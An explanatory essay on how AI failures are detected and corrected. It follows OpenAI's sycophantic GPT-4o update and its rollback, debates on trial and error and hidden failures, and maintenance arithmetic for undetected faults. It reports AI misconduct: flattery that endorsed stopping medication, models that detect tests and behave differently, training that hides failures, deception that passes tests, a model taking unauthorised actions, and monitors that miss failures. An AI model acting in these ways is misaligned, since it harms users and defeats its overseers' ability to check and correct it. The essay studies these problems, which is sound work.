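# Detecting AI failures and relying on feedback to correct them

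## How a failure leads to a correction

Safety in engineering, medicine and aviation relies heavily on feedback. Someone notices a failure and reports it, investigators look for the cause, and the people responsible change the equipment or the procedure. According to OSHwiki, the encyclopedia of the European Union's agency for safety at work, preventing incidents depends heavily on learning from earlier ones. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) use the same process because no test before release covers everything people will do with a system. But the process can't start until someone notices a failure, and some AI failures look like good work.

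### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An AI model is a program that gets its behaviour from training on large amounts of data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. In spring 2025, OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, ran on a model called GPT-4o. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company began releasing an updated version of the model to them on 24 April and finished the next day.

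The new version of ChatGPT flattered its users absurdly. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) recounts that when one user asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT answered that it had potential. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes more serious complaints that the chatbot encouraged people to stop taking their medication and endorsed conspiracy theories. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for this tendency to tell people what they want to hear.

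OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the timetable of the repair. Staff monitored early use of the model over the weekend and could see by Sunday 27 April that it was misbehaving. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation, as a stopgap. On Monday they began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The withdrawal was complete about five days after the first release.

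OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. Its offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of questions, generally looked good. Its A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small number of users trying the new version with those of other users, also looked good. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the new version's answers and were more likely to come back daily. The safety tests that could block a launch covered mostly harm by malicious users, and no test in the release process measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the A/B results, and later called this the wrong decision.

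Users exposed the problem by complaining in their own words, but their clicks on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons had helped to cause it. During training, OpenAI scores the model's answers and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a score based on those clicks, which record whether an answer pleased someone, as flattery usually does. By OpenAI's early assessment, this and several other changes together weakened the main score, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

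The complaints worked so well, Dai and colleagues point out, because the problem was serious and widespread and enough people posted about it for OpenAI to notice. It also helped that the fault was visible in the reply, that it was clear which product had produced it, and that one company could withdraw the model for everyone. Even so, the correction may have depended on a vocal minority, given how much the A/B testers had liked the model. Dai and colleagues also ask what subtler patterns might exist that never go viral.

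### Failures, incidents and near misses

Computer engineers have a standard definition of failure. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, defines it as an event in which a system's service departs from correct service. A system can fail because it does not meet its specification, or because the specification does not properly describe what the system is for. Bad specifications matter a good deal in AI because nobody can write down in full what a good answer is. OpenAI's April update was a failure even though it did very well on one measure the company had chosen, approval from test users. An AI system therefore fails whenever it does something other than what its users or operators need or have authorised, whether or not harm follows.

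A failure is hidden if the people using or running the system do not notice it in normal use. Avižienis and colleagues make a related distinction between signaled failures, where a checking mechanism in the system raises a warning, and unsignaled ones. A failure can be unsignaled without being hidden. Nothing in ChatGPT warned anyone about the flattery, for example, but users noticed it at once.

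An incident is a failure that caused harm or crossed a boundary that the operator had set. A near miss is an event that could have become an incident but did not. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) shows that usage of these terms varies. The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" by the harm that occurred, while the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, also accepts events that nearly caused harm. Mature high-risk industries routinely collect reports of near misses. AI has no widely adopted system for doing this, so developers have few ways of hearing about each other's near misses.

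### The correction chain

The correction chain, which leads from a failure to a working fix, has seven steps: noticing, attribution, reporting, investigation, repair, checking the repair and sharing the lesson. Workplace safety researchers have described similar sequences. Drupsteen-Sint (2014), in *Improving organisational safety through better learning from incidents and accidents*, divides learning from incidents into five phases and 13 steps, and finds that a bottleneck at any step can impede all the later ones. If each step succeeds only some of the time, the success rates multiply, so the whole chain succeeds less often than any single step.

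A company can miss a failure even when it is monitoring for harm. In March 2025, a month before the sycophantic update, OpenAI's leaders received a series of puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them in a way no person ever had. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company's investigators were then looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation. They were not searching conversations for signs of psychological distress, and OpenAI did not see how many disturbing conversations there were.

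Attribution means recognising that a given AI system caused a given event. Suppose a program that summarises medical records leaves out one of a patient's drugs, and the patient later falls ill. The doctors see the illness but may well attribute it to the patient's disease.

Someone who has made the connection must still tell a person who can act on it. Drupsteen-Sint ran focus groups in seven organisations and found that some employees held back reports because they feared blame, damage to their image or extra work. Others did not know what was worth reporting.

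An investigator may be unable to reproduce a failure without a record of what users entered. Sidhu and colleagues note that a company that builds a product on someone else's model cannot always monitor this material. Outside investigators also tend to arrive late. According to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026), 42 American state attorneys general served OpenAI on 12 June 2026 with a subpoena that covered records on sycophancy. The company had withdrawn the update more than a year earlier.

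Organisations can put a lot of effort into investigating failures and still fix few of them. In *Understanding adverse incident responses in mental health care*, staff described teams that spent so much time investigating incidents that they had little left to act on the findings. Some called the work an "industry". In *Handling Features of Patient Safety Incident Reporting Software*, 52 health professionals described shortcomings in how their organisations processed reports, and their most common complaint was that a report rarely led to any concrete change. Because these comments came only from people who had shortcomings to describe, they don't show how often reports lead to no change.

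A repair can also leave the underlying cause of a failure in place. In OSHwiki's example, a firm whose defective valve has caused an incident can fit a new valve of the same model or choose a more suitable type. OpenAI's rollback was closer to the first option. Experts told Fortune (2025) that fully addressing sycophancy would require more substantial changes in how companies develop and train their models.

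The GPT-4o case looks weakest in how OpenAI checked the repair. The company described the restored version as more balanced, but that version dated from late March. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, it was among the recent updates that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had called too sycophantic. OpenAI did not want to go back further and lose gains in mathematics, science and coding. Its release process included no test for sycophancy, so it had no ready way to measure how much the rollback had achieved. This weakness is common elsewhere. In Drupsteen-Sint's survey of Dutch safety professionals, which drew 303 complete responses from seven sectors, reporting and evaluation were the steps that most limited learning. Firms that evaluated at all tended to check whether someone had carried out the planned action, and seldom whether it had prevented a recurrence.

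Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, but OpenAI was still working on its own three years later. After the rollback, OpenAI began adding such tests to its release process and published a fairly detailed account of its mistakes, which other developers can learn from.

### Why some failures stay hidden

In the simplest case, a failure goes unnoticed because the output looks right. A fluent summary with one wrong figure reads just like a correct one, and a reader who has not seen the original has no reason to question the figure. This was part of the problem with GPT-4o's A/B test, where people liked the answers and judged them on that basis.

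Other harms appear late, or affect a small share of a very large population. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that after August 2025, OpenAI analysed a statistical sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users. That is about one user in 1,400, so hardly anyone would notice a pattern among people they know, but it amounts to 560,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users. We can't tell from this figure how many of them ChatGPT harmed, because some would have been ill anyway. No single user could have reported the pattern, so OpenAI had to look for it across many conversations.

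Sometimes people notice a harm but do not trace it to the AI. Dai and colleagues, who propose pooling individual reports about a system to reveal patterns, use the hypothetical example of a bank whose lending algorithm turns down financially healthy Black applicants more often than others. Each of these applicants knows about the refusal, but banks refuse loans every day, and one applicant cannot see how the algorithm treated the rest.

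A system may also behave differently when someone is observing it. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release for an international scientific assessment, says that some models can now distinguish a test from real use and alter their behaviour accordingly. This is harder to deal with than a wrong figure in a summary, which a careful check against the original would reveal. If a model recognises the check, more checks of the same kind may only produce good behaviour during those checks.

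### Agents, transcripts and monitors

A chatbot's user can at least read the reply. An agent is an AI model that takes actions over many steps, such as running code or using websites, and its user may see only the final result. The rest is in the transcript, the stored record of the instructions the model received and what it wrote and did in one run. A transcript may include the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes while working towards an answer.

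The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published lessons from a joint exercise in testing agents. One was that the path an agent takes deserves as much attention as the outcome. Written reasoning can reveal unsafe behaviour in a run that ended harmlessly. Such a run may be a near miss, and someone who looks only at the result won't notice it.

People cannot read every transcript, so developers use monitors. A monitor is a program, often an AI model, that reads a system's inputs, outputs, actions or reasoning and flags suspected failures. Its recall is the share of real failures it finds, and a false alarm is a flag on something that was not a failure. A more sensitive monitor usually produces more alerts for staff to sort through. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of incidents in cloud services for generative AI, in which people rather than automated monitors reported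 38.3% of the incidents. The monitors clearly had gaps, but the figure does not show how large they were because it leaves out incidents that neither people nor monitors caught.

Active monitoring means searching for failures without waiting for a report, for example by using monitors or by sampling conversations, as OpenAI did after August 2025. Spontaneous reporting depends on someone noticing a problem and choosing to report it. The detection delay is the time between the start of a failure and its discovery by someone who can act on it. Spontaneous reporting helped keep this delay to about three days for the April update, but OpenAI learned the scale of distress among its users only months after the first emails.

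Which AI failures go through all seven steps of the correction chain soon enough to limit the harm? When nobody notices a failure, or nobody connects it with the AI, which forms of active monitoring can replace a report? What share of failures would they catch, and how many false alarms would they raise?

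## Arguments for and against learning from failures

Scholars were arguing about trial and error in technology decades before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Both sides accepted that nobody can foresee everything a new technology will do, so people must either learn from its failures or try to prevent failures they have never seen.

### Collingridge on correctable decisions

David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that while a technology is young, people can change it easily but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, control has become "costly and slow". Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), point out that later writers often cite this dilemma but engage much less with the rest of his work, including his remedies.

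Collingridge's main remedy was to choose technologies assuming that some choices would be wrong. He favoured technologies that are insensitive to error, meaning that people can find and fix a mistake quickly and that the mistake costs little compared with having chosen correctly. He called the cost of fixing a mistake the control cost. Someone who can't estimate it in advance should prefer options with low fixed costs, because abandoning them loses less. His case studies included nuclear power, large irrigation schemes and the American space shuttle. Projects like these have large units, long lead times and specialised infrastructure. They may bring economies of scale once running, but mistakes are slow and expensive to undo.

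OpenAI's April 2025 update was easy to reverse in one respect, since the rollback took only about a day. But the company refused to go back further and lose newer abilities, which is a small example of what Collingridge called entrenchment, where a developed technology is hard to reshape.

Collingridge's account, together with the steps of the correction chain, suggests five conditions for trial and error to work. People must be able to notice an error, and to notice it soon. The damage must stay limited in the meantime. People must also be able to trace the damage to its cause and reverse the decision behind it. Collingridge's definitions include speed, limited damage and reversibility. To help people notice errors, he also wanted scrutiny of a technology to continue for as long as debate was possible, even after the technology had become entrenched.

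He also explained how experts could keep missing an error. Genus and Stirling list unequal funding for different sides, official secrecy, and the dominance of a field by a few people. Their example of dominance is Kehoe, the leading authority on environmental lead in the 1930s, whose findings became the basis for a mistaken limit on safe exposure.

*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, compares the dilemma with practice, considering knowledge and control separately. Its list of the risks that have been hardest to manage includes those that depend strongly on how people respond to an innovation and those that come from diffuse, weakly defined capabilities. A general-purpose chatbot fits both descriptions quite well.

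### Wildavsky's defence of error

Aaron Wildavsky, a political scientist at Berkeley, defended risk-taking more boldly. He wrote to the journal *American Scientist* on 1 April 1979, four days after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. In *Trial Without Error*, Wildavsky (1979) wrote, "Without error there is no learning." He argued that someone who must know how everything will turn out before acting can't do anything new. Fewer trials also mean fewer mistakes to learn from, so more errors remain uncorrected.

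Wildavsky also argued that preventing harm can cost too much. The harms that might occur are endless, and guarding against all of them is so expensive that small organisations drop out, leaving a few large ones that respond to trouble in the same way. A serious surprise then becomes less likely, but more damaging if it comes. He preferred to invest in resilience, the capacity to overcome difficulties after they occur, which he thought depended on variety. He would therefore have wanted to limit nuclear power if it had been about to dominate the energy industry.

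In the letter, he recommended guarding against the most likely or most dangerous evils and balancing such precautions with resilience. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), Wildavsky argued that learning from error is usually the better strategy, but accepted that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. Wildavsky and Weiner had already written in *The Prophylactic Presidency* (1978) that a society in which the slightest error seemed able to spread into catastrophe would need to anticipate the difficulties from which it could not recover.

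Wildavsky therefore explicitly grants that damage must be limited, but his letter has much less about noticing failures. He expected that "whatever was missed would be countered as and after it occurred", which assumes that people will see it occur. That assumption was natural that week, when the whole country knew that a reactor had overheated, but it is harder to make about a lending program that quietly turns down the wrong applicants.

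### Iterative deployment

OpenAI has made a similar case for iterative deployment of AI, which means releasing more capable models in steps and learning from how people use them. In 2022, after two years of letting outside developers build on its models, OpenAI reported that misuse often took different forms from those it had feared most. This partly supports Wildavsky's view that people who try to anticipate dangers tend to guard against the wrong ones. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) called for a "tight feedback loop of rapid learning and careful iteration". AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of the work that people do. The company wanted society to adapt gradually, while the stakes were relatively low.

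OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) bases the case for learning from failures on gradual progress. The company had once expected AGI to arrive in a sudden jump, which would leave little to learn from weaker systems. It now expected a series of steadily more useful systems, with people learning from each one how to make the next one safe. It said that lessons from earlier models are useful but not definitive for later ones. It also acknowledged that risks might one day become unacceptable, in which case it might test models only in controlled settings or limit them to trusted users.

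As an example of its older thinking, OpenAI cited its 2019 decision to withhold GPT-2, an early language model, over fears of misuse. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at the company, disagrees and argues that the gradual release of GPT-2 was already iterative, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*. Brundage's reading fits Collingridge's advice better, because OpenAI released a smaller version first, and a staged release is a trial that keeps the possible damage small.

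### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, which would leave time to correct mistakes. Their example is the self-driving car, where better technology allowed driving in more realistic conditions, which produced better data, which improved the technology again. This process took more than two decades because safety concerns limited how much developers could expand in each round, whereas AlphaZero, a program that learns chess by playing against itself, completes a comparable loop in a few hours.

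Proponents of learning from failures agree that testing alone misses problems that seem obvious later. Sydney, an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, behaved wildly in long conversations, apparently because its developers had not expected anyone to go beyond a few exchanges. That failure was easy to notice and did little damage, which makes it a favorable example for their argument.

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that harm can be difficult to trace. People can fairly easily attribute harm from a transport accident to the product, and the company's reputation suffers immediately. The algorithms that choose posts for social media feeds are also a kind of AI, but attributing social harms to them is extremely hard, and the research remains contested. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some future uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media. They also name cases in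 which their optimism about accidents could be wrong. For instance, a single agent that controlled almost every consumer device could cause catastrophic data loss.

Reversibility is more awkward for them. They recommend designing systems whose actions people can undo. But they also cautiously favour open release, in which a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned). A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, as OpenAI did in 2025, but it can't recall weights that other people have already downloaded.

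### Accidents that allow no second try

The sociologist Charles Perrow drew a gloomier conclusion from the accident that prompted Wildavsky's letter. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex, so that parts interact in ways operators cannot foresee or follow, and tightly coupled, so that trouble spreads before anyone can step in. In such systems, small faults that would be harmless alone combine into a disaster. Fixing the faults that combined in one accident may do little to prevent the next, and each added safety device is another part that can interact with the rest.

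Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, apply this theory to AI models and conclude that severe incidents are inevitable over time. They take this as a reason for more feedback, because developers need to hear about the accidents that checks before release fail to prevent. Their argument is compatible with Perrow's view, since reports can still reduce accidents whose causes recur. Lodge (2009) also takes a moderate position, arguing that different technologies require different organisational responses to such accidents.

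The accidents Perrow describes are easy to notice. The operators at Three Mile Island knew that something was wrong, though they struggled to work out what. His theory mainly gives reason to doubt that there will be time to correct a failure and that the damage will be limited.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom went further in *Existential Risks* (2002), a paper about events that would wipe out humanity or permanently cripple its prospects. He argued that trial and error cannot work for these events because there would be no opportunity to learn from the error. This is hard to dispute, and Wildavsky had conceded something close to it. But many smaller failures that people can recover from may come before such a disaster. Whether people learn enough from these failures depends on how closely they resemble the disaster and on whether anyone notices them.

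### How correction could hide failures

John Wentworth's *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022) is about failures that nobody sees. Wentworth works on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. He agrees that trying a design, seeing what goes wrong and trying again works well in most technical fields, but he expects the worst outcomes from AI to occur where this process breaks down.

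His main example is a software executive who is tired of error messages. The executive pays developers for changes that reduce the number of messages on a dashboard and docks their pay for changes that increase it. Some developers fix faults, but developers can also stop the software from reporting faults, so that it fails silently. The dashboard improves, but over time the customers' experience gets worse.

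Wentworth thinks reinforcement learning from human feedback works in the same way. In this widely used form of training, people judge a model's outputs, and training makes the kinds they approve of more likely. If people systematically overlook certain mistakes, training favours those mistakes over ones that people catch. This can happen without the model intending to deceive anyone, so the problem can arise even in weak systems.

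Paul Christiano, who helped develop this training method, described a slower process in *What failure looks like* (2019), which Wentworth quotes at length. Institutions use AI to pursue goals that are easy to measure, and the measures gradually stop matching what people want. Police forces that aim to reduce complaints and increase people's sense of security could end up suppressing complaints and hiding their own failures. For a while, people notice such problems and improve the measures. Christiano expects this work to eventually become too complex for human reasoning, and there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

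More capable systems may also hide failures deliberately. In *AI safety seems hard to measure* (2022), Holden Karnofsky contrasts AI with car safety, where researchers can usually trust a design that passes its tests. He gives four reasons for doubting good results in AI. One is the "Lance Armstrong problem", that a test may not distinguish an AI system that behaves well from one that only appears to. Armstrong, the cyclist, seemed unusually clean because he had a sophisticated operation for concealing his drug use. Another is the "King Lear problem", that a system that behaves well while people are in control may stop when they no longer are.

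The shared argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Developers correct only the failures that they or their tests detect.
2. Some failures look like success to whoever is checking.
3. Training that rewards good-looking results can improve a system's score by making it succeed or by making its failures harder to see.
4. Over many rounds, training does some of both.
5. Nothing else reveals the hidden failures, or contains them, before they do serious damage.

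It follows that developers can keep correcting a system until they see no more failures, and still have a dangerous one.

### Removing failures and hiding them

Developers can sometimes correct failures they have not detected. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model built to work alone for long periods. The model had taken actions that its users had not authorised, and OpenAI's existing tests had missed this. The company found that its models remembered instructions less well during long runs, so it trained the new model to remember them better. A repair like this could also prevent unnoticed failures if they had the same cause. Wentworth worries about developers who see a symptom and simply train until it stops appearing.

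However, finding the cause of a failure does not guarantee that developers can fix it. *Truth and Advantage* (2023), a reply to a draft of Karnofsky's essay, argues that developers may foresee a problem and still be unable to solve it, because it comes from the abilities that make the system useful. As a system gets better at working out truths from hints, it will also work out some inconvenient ones.

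The claim that training hides failures is easily confused with a weaker claim, that training leaves already hidden failures in place. Wentworth's argument depends on the stronger claim, that training also creates new hidden failures. Suppose a system fails in 100 different ways and its developers can see 80 of them. If they fix all 80, the 20 hidden failures remain. The system is far better than before, although it looks better than it is because none of its remaining failures are visible. Now suppose instead that training turns 60 of the visible failures into correct behaviour and the other 20 into failures that nobody can see. The system then has 40 hidden failures, up from 20.

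Even then, the total has fallen from 100 to 40. Correction has made the system more dangerous only if a hidden failure does much more harm than a visible one. That is plausible in some settings, because a hidden failure lasts longer and a clean record encourages people to trust the system with more important work.

Both processes played a part in the GPT-4o update. Training on users' clicks helped produce flattery that looked like success to test users, though it was crude enough that other users complained. The rollback removed the obvious flattery but probably left a milder kind in place. One case can't show how often this happens, but researchers have begun to test the effect in experiments.

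Wentworth considers the objection that his argument proves too much, since large organisations constantly reward people for hiding problems and humanity has survived. He replies that organisations do hide their problems, often until a disaster exposes them, and that humanity survived because it was hard to wipe out with twentieth-century technology. He thereby concedes that people have long lived with hidden failures because the damage was limited, so the danger from AI depends heavily on how much damage a system can do before someone notices.

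### Whether small failures come first

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that organisations do not hand important decisions to a system until it has proved reliable on less important ones. They imagine someone telling a robot to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. A robot that took this literally might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips, and its owners would shut it down and redesign it. A system with the same fault would therefore never get to run a factory.

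This works for a fault that appears in easy tasks. It works less well against Karnofsky's King Lear problem, where a system passes every lower-stakes test but changes when it gains power. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem to address during development and use, and point out that tests for it are already a standard part of evaluating powerful models. That plan is reasonable, but it makes the early warnings depend on the quality of the tests. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to their essay, argues that even if AI's effects arrive gradually at first, that does not show that AI will continue to behave like earlier technologies.

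Wentworth offers leaded petrol as a case in which small failures gave too little warning. It solved a real problem by making engines run more smoothly. A test would have had to run for decades on a large scale to reveal the harm, and he says that is effectively what happened. Genus and Stirling's account of Kehoe suggests that slow feedback was only part of the problem. When one expert's findings determine the official limit, evidence against that limit is less likely to be considered. More independent research might have shortened the delay even though the harm was slow to appear.

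In another of his examples, the evidence of danger is available immediately. Someone asks an AI model to design a cheap fusion generator for a garage, and the design works perfectly, but nobody thinks to ask whether it could easily be turned into a bomb. The model could have answered correctly, but ordinary use would never have prompted the question. Testing helps here only if someone tries to misuse the design, which is one reason to employ people whose job is to look for dangers.

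OpenAI's troubles with its long-running model could count as the kind of early warning that Narayanan and Kapoor expect. The failures occurred during limited internal use, and the company paused access. This case supports the idea that some warnings come early, but it can't show that every serious failure will be preceded by one.

### Whether partial signals are enough

In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025), Max Harms answers Wentworth by arguing that a test can be useful without being perfect. He imagines an AI system of roughly human ability that its makers have trained, imperfectly, to accept correction. They watch it closely and try to improve it step by step. Harms and Wentworth both think that building a superintelligent system this way would be reckless and would probably fail, but they disagree about whether anyone can know in advance that it must fail.

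Harms compares the developers to an algebra teacher who rewards correct answers. A student might get them by cheating, memorising a few tricks, or reading the teacher's face. The teacher can search for devices, set harder questions, leave the room, and ask for an essay on the principles. Harms argues that each test the student passes is evidence that they understand algebra, though none proves it.

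Wentworth replied in the comments that this seldom works in practice. People choose something easy to observe as a stand-in for something hard to observe, and they misunderstand how the two are related. He wrote that the new observation can be as likely to move their beliefs in the wrong direction as in the right one. He would rather ignore such signals.

Passing a test is evidence of safety only to the extent that a safe system is more likely to pass than an unsafe one. Suppose 95% of safe systems would pass and 50% of unsafe ones would. A pass then nearly doubles the odds that the system is safe. If unsafe systems can recognise the test and behave well during it, their pass rate might rise to 95% too, and a pass would not change the odds. Harms assumes that developers can find tests that unsafe systems are less likely to pass, but Wentworth doubts that developers can tell whether they have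 found one.

Wentworth's advice seems too strong as a general rule. Developers can learn something about a test by trying it on systems with known faults, although unknown kinds of faults may behave differently. He also allows an exception for fields that make progress through market feedback, provided that a reasonable fraction of customers can recognise problems. Something like this happened with GPT-4o, where a vocal minority may have been enough. Such feedback would not help the applicants whom a biased lending program turned down.

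Harms also roughly estimated the chance that each of three dangers would ruin the project, giving 25% to a sudden jump in ability, 50% to deception, and 70% to confusion about what the developers were aiming at. If these dangers are independent, the chance of avoiding all of them is 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 11%. Someone can therefore have a partial answer to every objection and still expect to fail. Harms described the exercise as thinking out loud, so the figures are guesses rather than measurements.

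### Containing damage and improving detection

Some safeguards work even when nobody notices a failure. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend giving each system access only to the resources it needs. A program with no access to the payment system cannot misuse it. They also suggest circuit breakers that stop an operation when it crosses a set limit. OpenAI's 2025 statement describes stacking several defences so that all of them would have to fail before an incident occurred.

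Such barriers are the best answer to the claim that nothing limits the damage from an undetected failure. They work best against a sudden, forbidden action, because an engineer can decide in advance where to put the barrier. They are less effective against a long series of permitted actions that are each slightly wrong, such as bad advice or skewed lending decisions. Also, if several defences miss the same failures, they offer less protection than their number suggests.

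In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan restated the case for resilience a year after their first essay, writing mainly about people who misuse AI. Their precedent is the spread of computer worms, which did billions of dollars of damage. Society responded with better software updates, automated testing and rewards for people who reported weaknesses, without restricting access to computers. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the transition was painful and that attackers had the advantage for a time. They also call governments' record on resilience underwhelming, and defences that governments have not yet built can't limit the damage from the AI systems people are using now.

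Detection can also improve. Narayanan and Kapoor expect advances in AI to help people detect deception, and they note that developers can examine the inside of a model, which nobody can do with a deceitful employee. Karnofsky has become more hopeful about feedback since 2022. In a 2025 interview with Wiblin, when he was working at Anthropic, he said the field had moved from frustrating theoretical work with little feedback to plenty of concrete projects. But researchers can get more feedback on their projects and still miss the failures he had compared to Armstrong's doping.

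OpenAI reported in July 2026 that it had built a monitor that follows a model's whole run and can pause it, because a series of actions may be unacceptable even when each one looks harmless. When OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

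This was a sensible fix, and OpenAI checked it more carefully than it had checked the GPT-4o rollback. But people had already found the failures in the replay, so the result does not show how many unfamiliar ones the monitor would miss. The low failure count in the following weeks is even weaker evidence, because it may have left out failures the monitor missed.

OpenAI concluded that the experience supported iterative deployment, provided developers limit access, monitor closely and can pause or roll back. In August it paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). In a later policy statement, OpenAI cited a warning by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that the rapid rise of machine intelligence calls for "extreme caution". The company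 said it would push for international agreement on when AI development should slow down or stop.

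## The arithmetic of undetected failures

OpenAI's clean record in the weeks after its July 2026 repair was ambiguous. Maintenance engineers have long had the same problem with equipment such as fire alarms, which are silent both when they are broken and when there is no fire. Engineers have therefore worked out how long such a fault is likely to last and how often someone needs to check for it. Much of their arithmetic applies to AI, though some of its assumptions do not.

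### Hidden failures in aircraft

*Reliability-Centered Maintenance* (Nowlan and Heap, 1978), a guide written at United Airlines for the US Department of Defense, sorts aircraft failures by their consequences. Hidden failures, one of its categories, have no immediate effect but make a combination of failures more likely. For example, some aircraft have two concentric shafts controlling the elevator, so that the crew keeps control if one breaks. If nobody notices the first break, the second will be critical.

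Suppose two parts each have a 1% chance of failing during a flight. If both are working at takeoff, both will fail on about one flight in 10,000. If one has already failed unnoticed, the other will fail on one flight in 100, leaving neither working. The hidden failure has made the accident 100 times more likely, although every flight so far has gone normally.

Nowlan and Heap's remedy was the scheduled failure-finding task, an inspection for failures that have already happened but that the crew would not notice during normal duties. Some functions, such as the engine fire warning, were important enough to test before every flight. Designers could also add an instrument that made the failure visible. If planners were unsure whether a crew would notice a failure, they were generally supposed to assume it would not. An AI developer following the same rule would search for any failure that users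 might not report.

Hidden AI failures can do direct harm, which Nowlan and Heap ruled out for hidden failures because the crew would notice it. A lending program that turns down the wrong applicants harms people from its first day, and the damage grows for as long as the failure stays hidden. Their claim does hold for an AI monitor that has stopped working, which does no damage until there is something to flag.

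### The share of time spent in a failed state

Engineers who follow IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, classify dangerous failures by how they are discovered. According to a text from NTNU, a Norwegian technical university, automatic diagnostics detect some of these failures and raise an alarm. The others, called "dangerous undetected" failures, stay hidden until a periodic proof test reveals them or someone needs the equipment and finds that it does not work.

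Suppose a part suffers undetected failures at a constant rate λ. Engineers test it at intervals of length T, and each test finds any failure, which they repair at once. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, derive the share of time the part spends in a failed state:

1. The chance that the part has failed by time t after a test is 1 − e^(−λt), which is close to λt when λt is small.
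2. This chance therefore rises in almost a straight line, from zero just after one test to λT just before the next.
3. Its average over the interval is about λT/2.

In one example, a part has two undetected failures per million hours and is tested once a year. The failure rate multiplied by the test interval, λT, is about 0.0175, and the part is broken for about half that fraction of the time. This is about 0.9%, or an average of 77 hours a year, but the hours are not spread evenly across the years. Engineers can expect about 56 yearly tests to pass before one finds a failure, and by then the part will have been broken for about six months on average.

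The approximation λT/2 gets less accurate as λT grows. Nowlan and Heap considered a function that fails once per 2,000 hours and is checked every 500. It is certain to work just after a check and has a 78% chance of working just before the next, so they took the average, 89%, as its availability, which puts it in a failed state 11% of the time. λT/2 gives 12.5%, and the exact answer is 11.5%.

An AI model does not wear out, so λ is instead the rate at which updates, changed instructions or new kinds of use introduce hidden failures. If one appeared about every ten months and the developer ran perfect tests every month, the system would have a hidden failure about 5% of the time. A constant rate is a rough assumption, because a developer may change many things in one release and then nothing for weeks.

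### Tests that sometimes miss a failure

Gabriel, Menck and Hildebrandt (2016), in *Pfd formulae considering imperfect proof tests*, call the assumption of perfect tests overly optimistic for many applications, because a realistic test of a running plant can be infeasible or dangerous. Suppose instead that each test finds an existing failure with probability d, whatever happened in earlier tests. A failure starts, on average, half an interval before the next test. Finding it takes 1/d tests on average, so it lasts for another 1/d − 1 intervals after that first test. The mean detection delay is

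T/2 + T(1/d − 1) = T(1/d − 1/2).

The delay can be turned into a number of people. OpenAI says that more than 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese news report from December 2026. Suppose a hidden failure harms one user in 100,000 each week, and different people each time. That is 12,000 people a week. With a test every 30 days, the averages are:

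| Chance that a test finds the failure (d) | Mean detection delay | People harmed before discovery |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 days | 26,000 |
| 0.5 | 45 days | 77,000 |
| 0.2 | 135 days | 231,000 |
| 0.05 | 585 days | 1,000,000 |

Some failures last much longer than the mean. At d = 0.2, about 7% would escape 12 monthly tests in a row.

If this model is right, switching to weekly tests at d = 0.2 would cut the mean delay from 135 days to about 32. When d is small, halving the interval between tests shortens the delay about as much as doubling d, so a developer could make up for a weak test by running it often, though this would also produce more false alarms.

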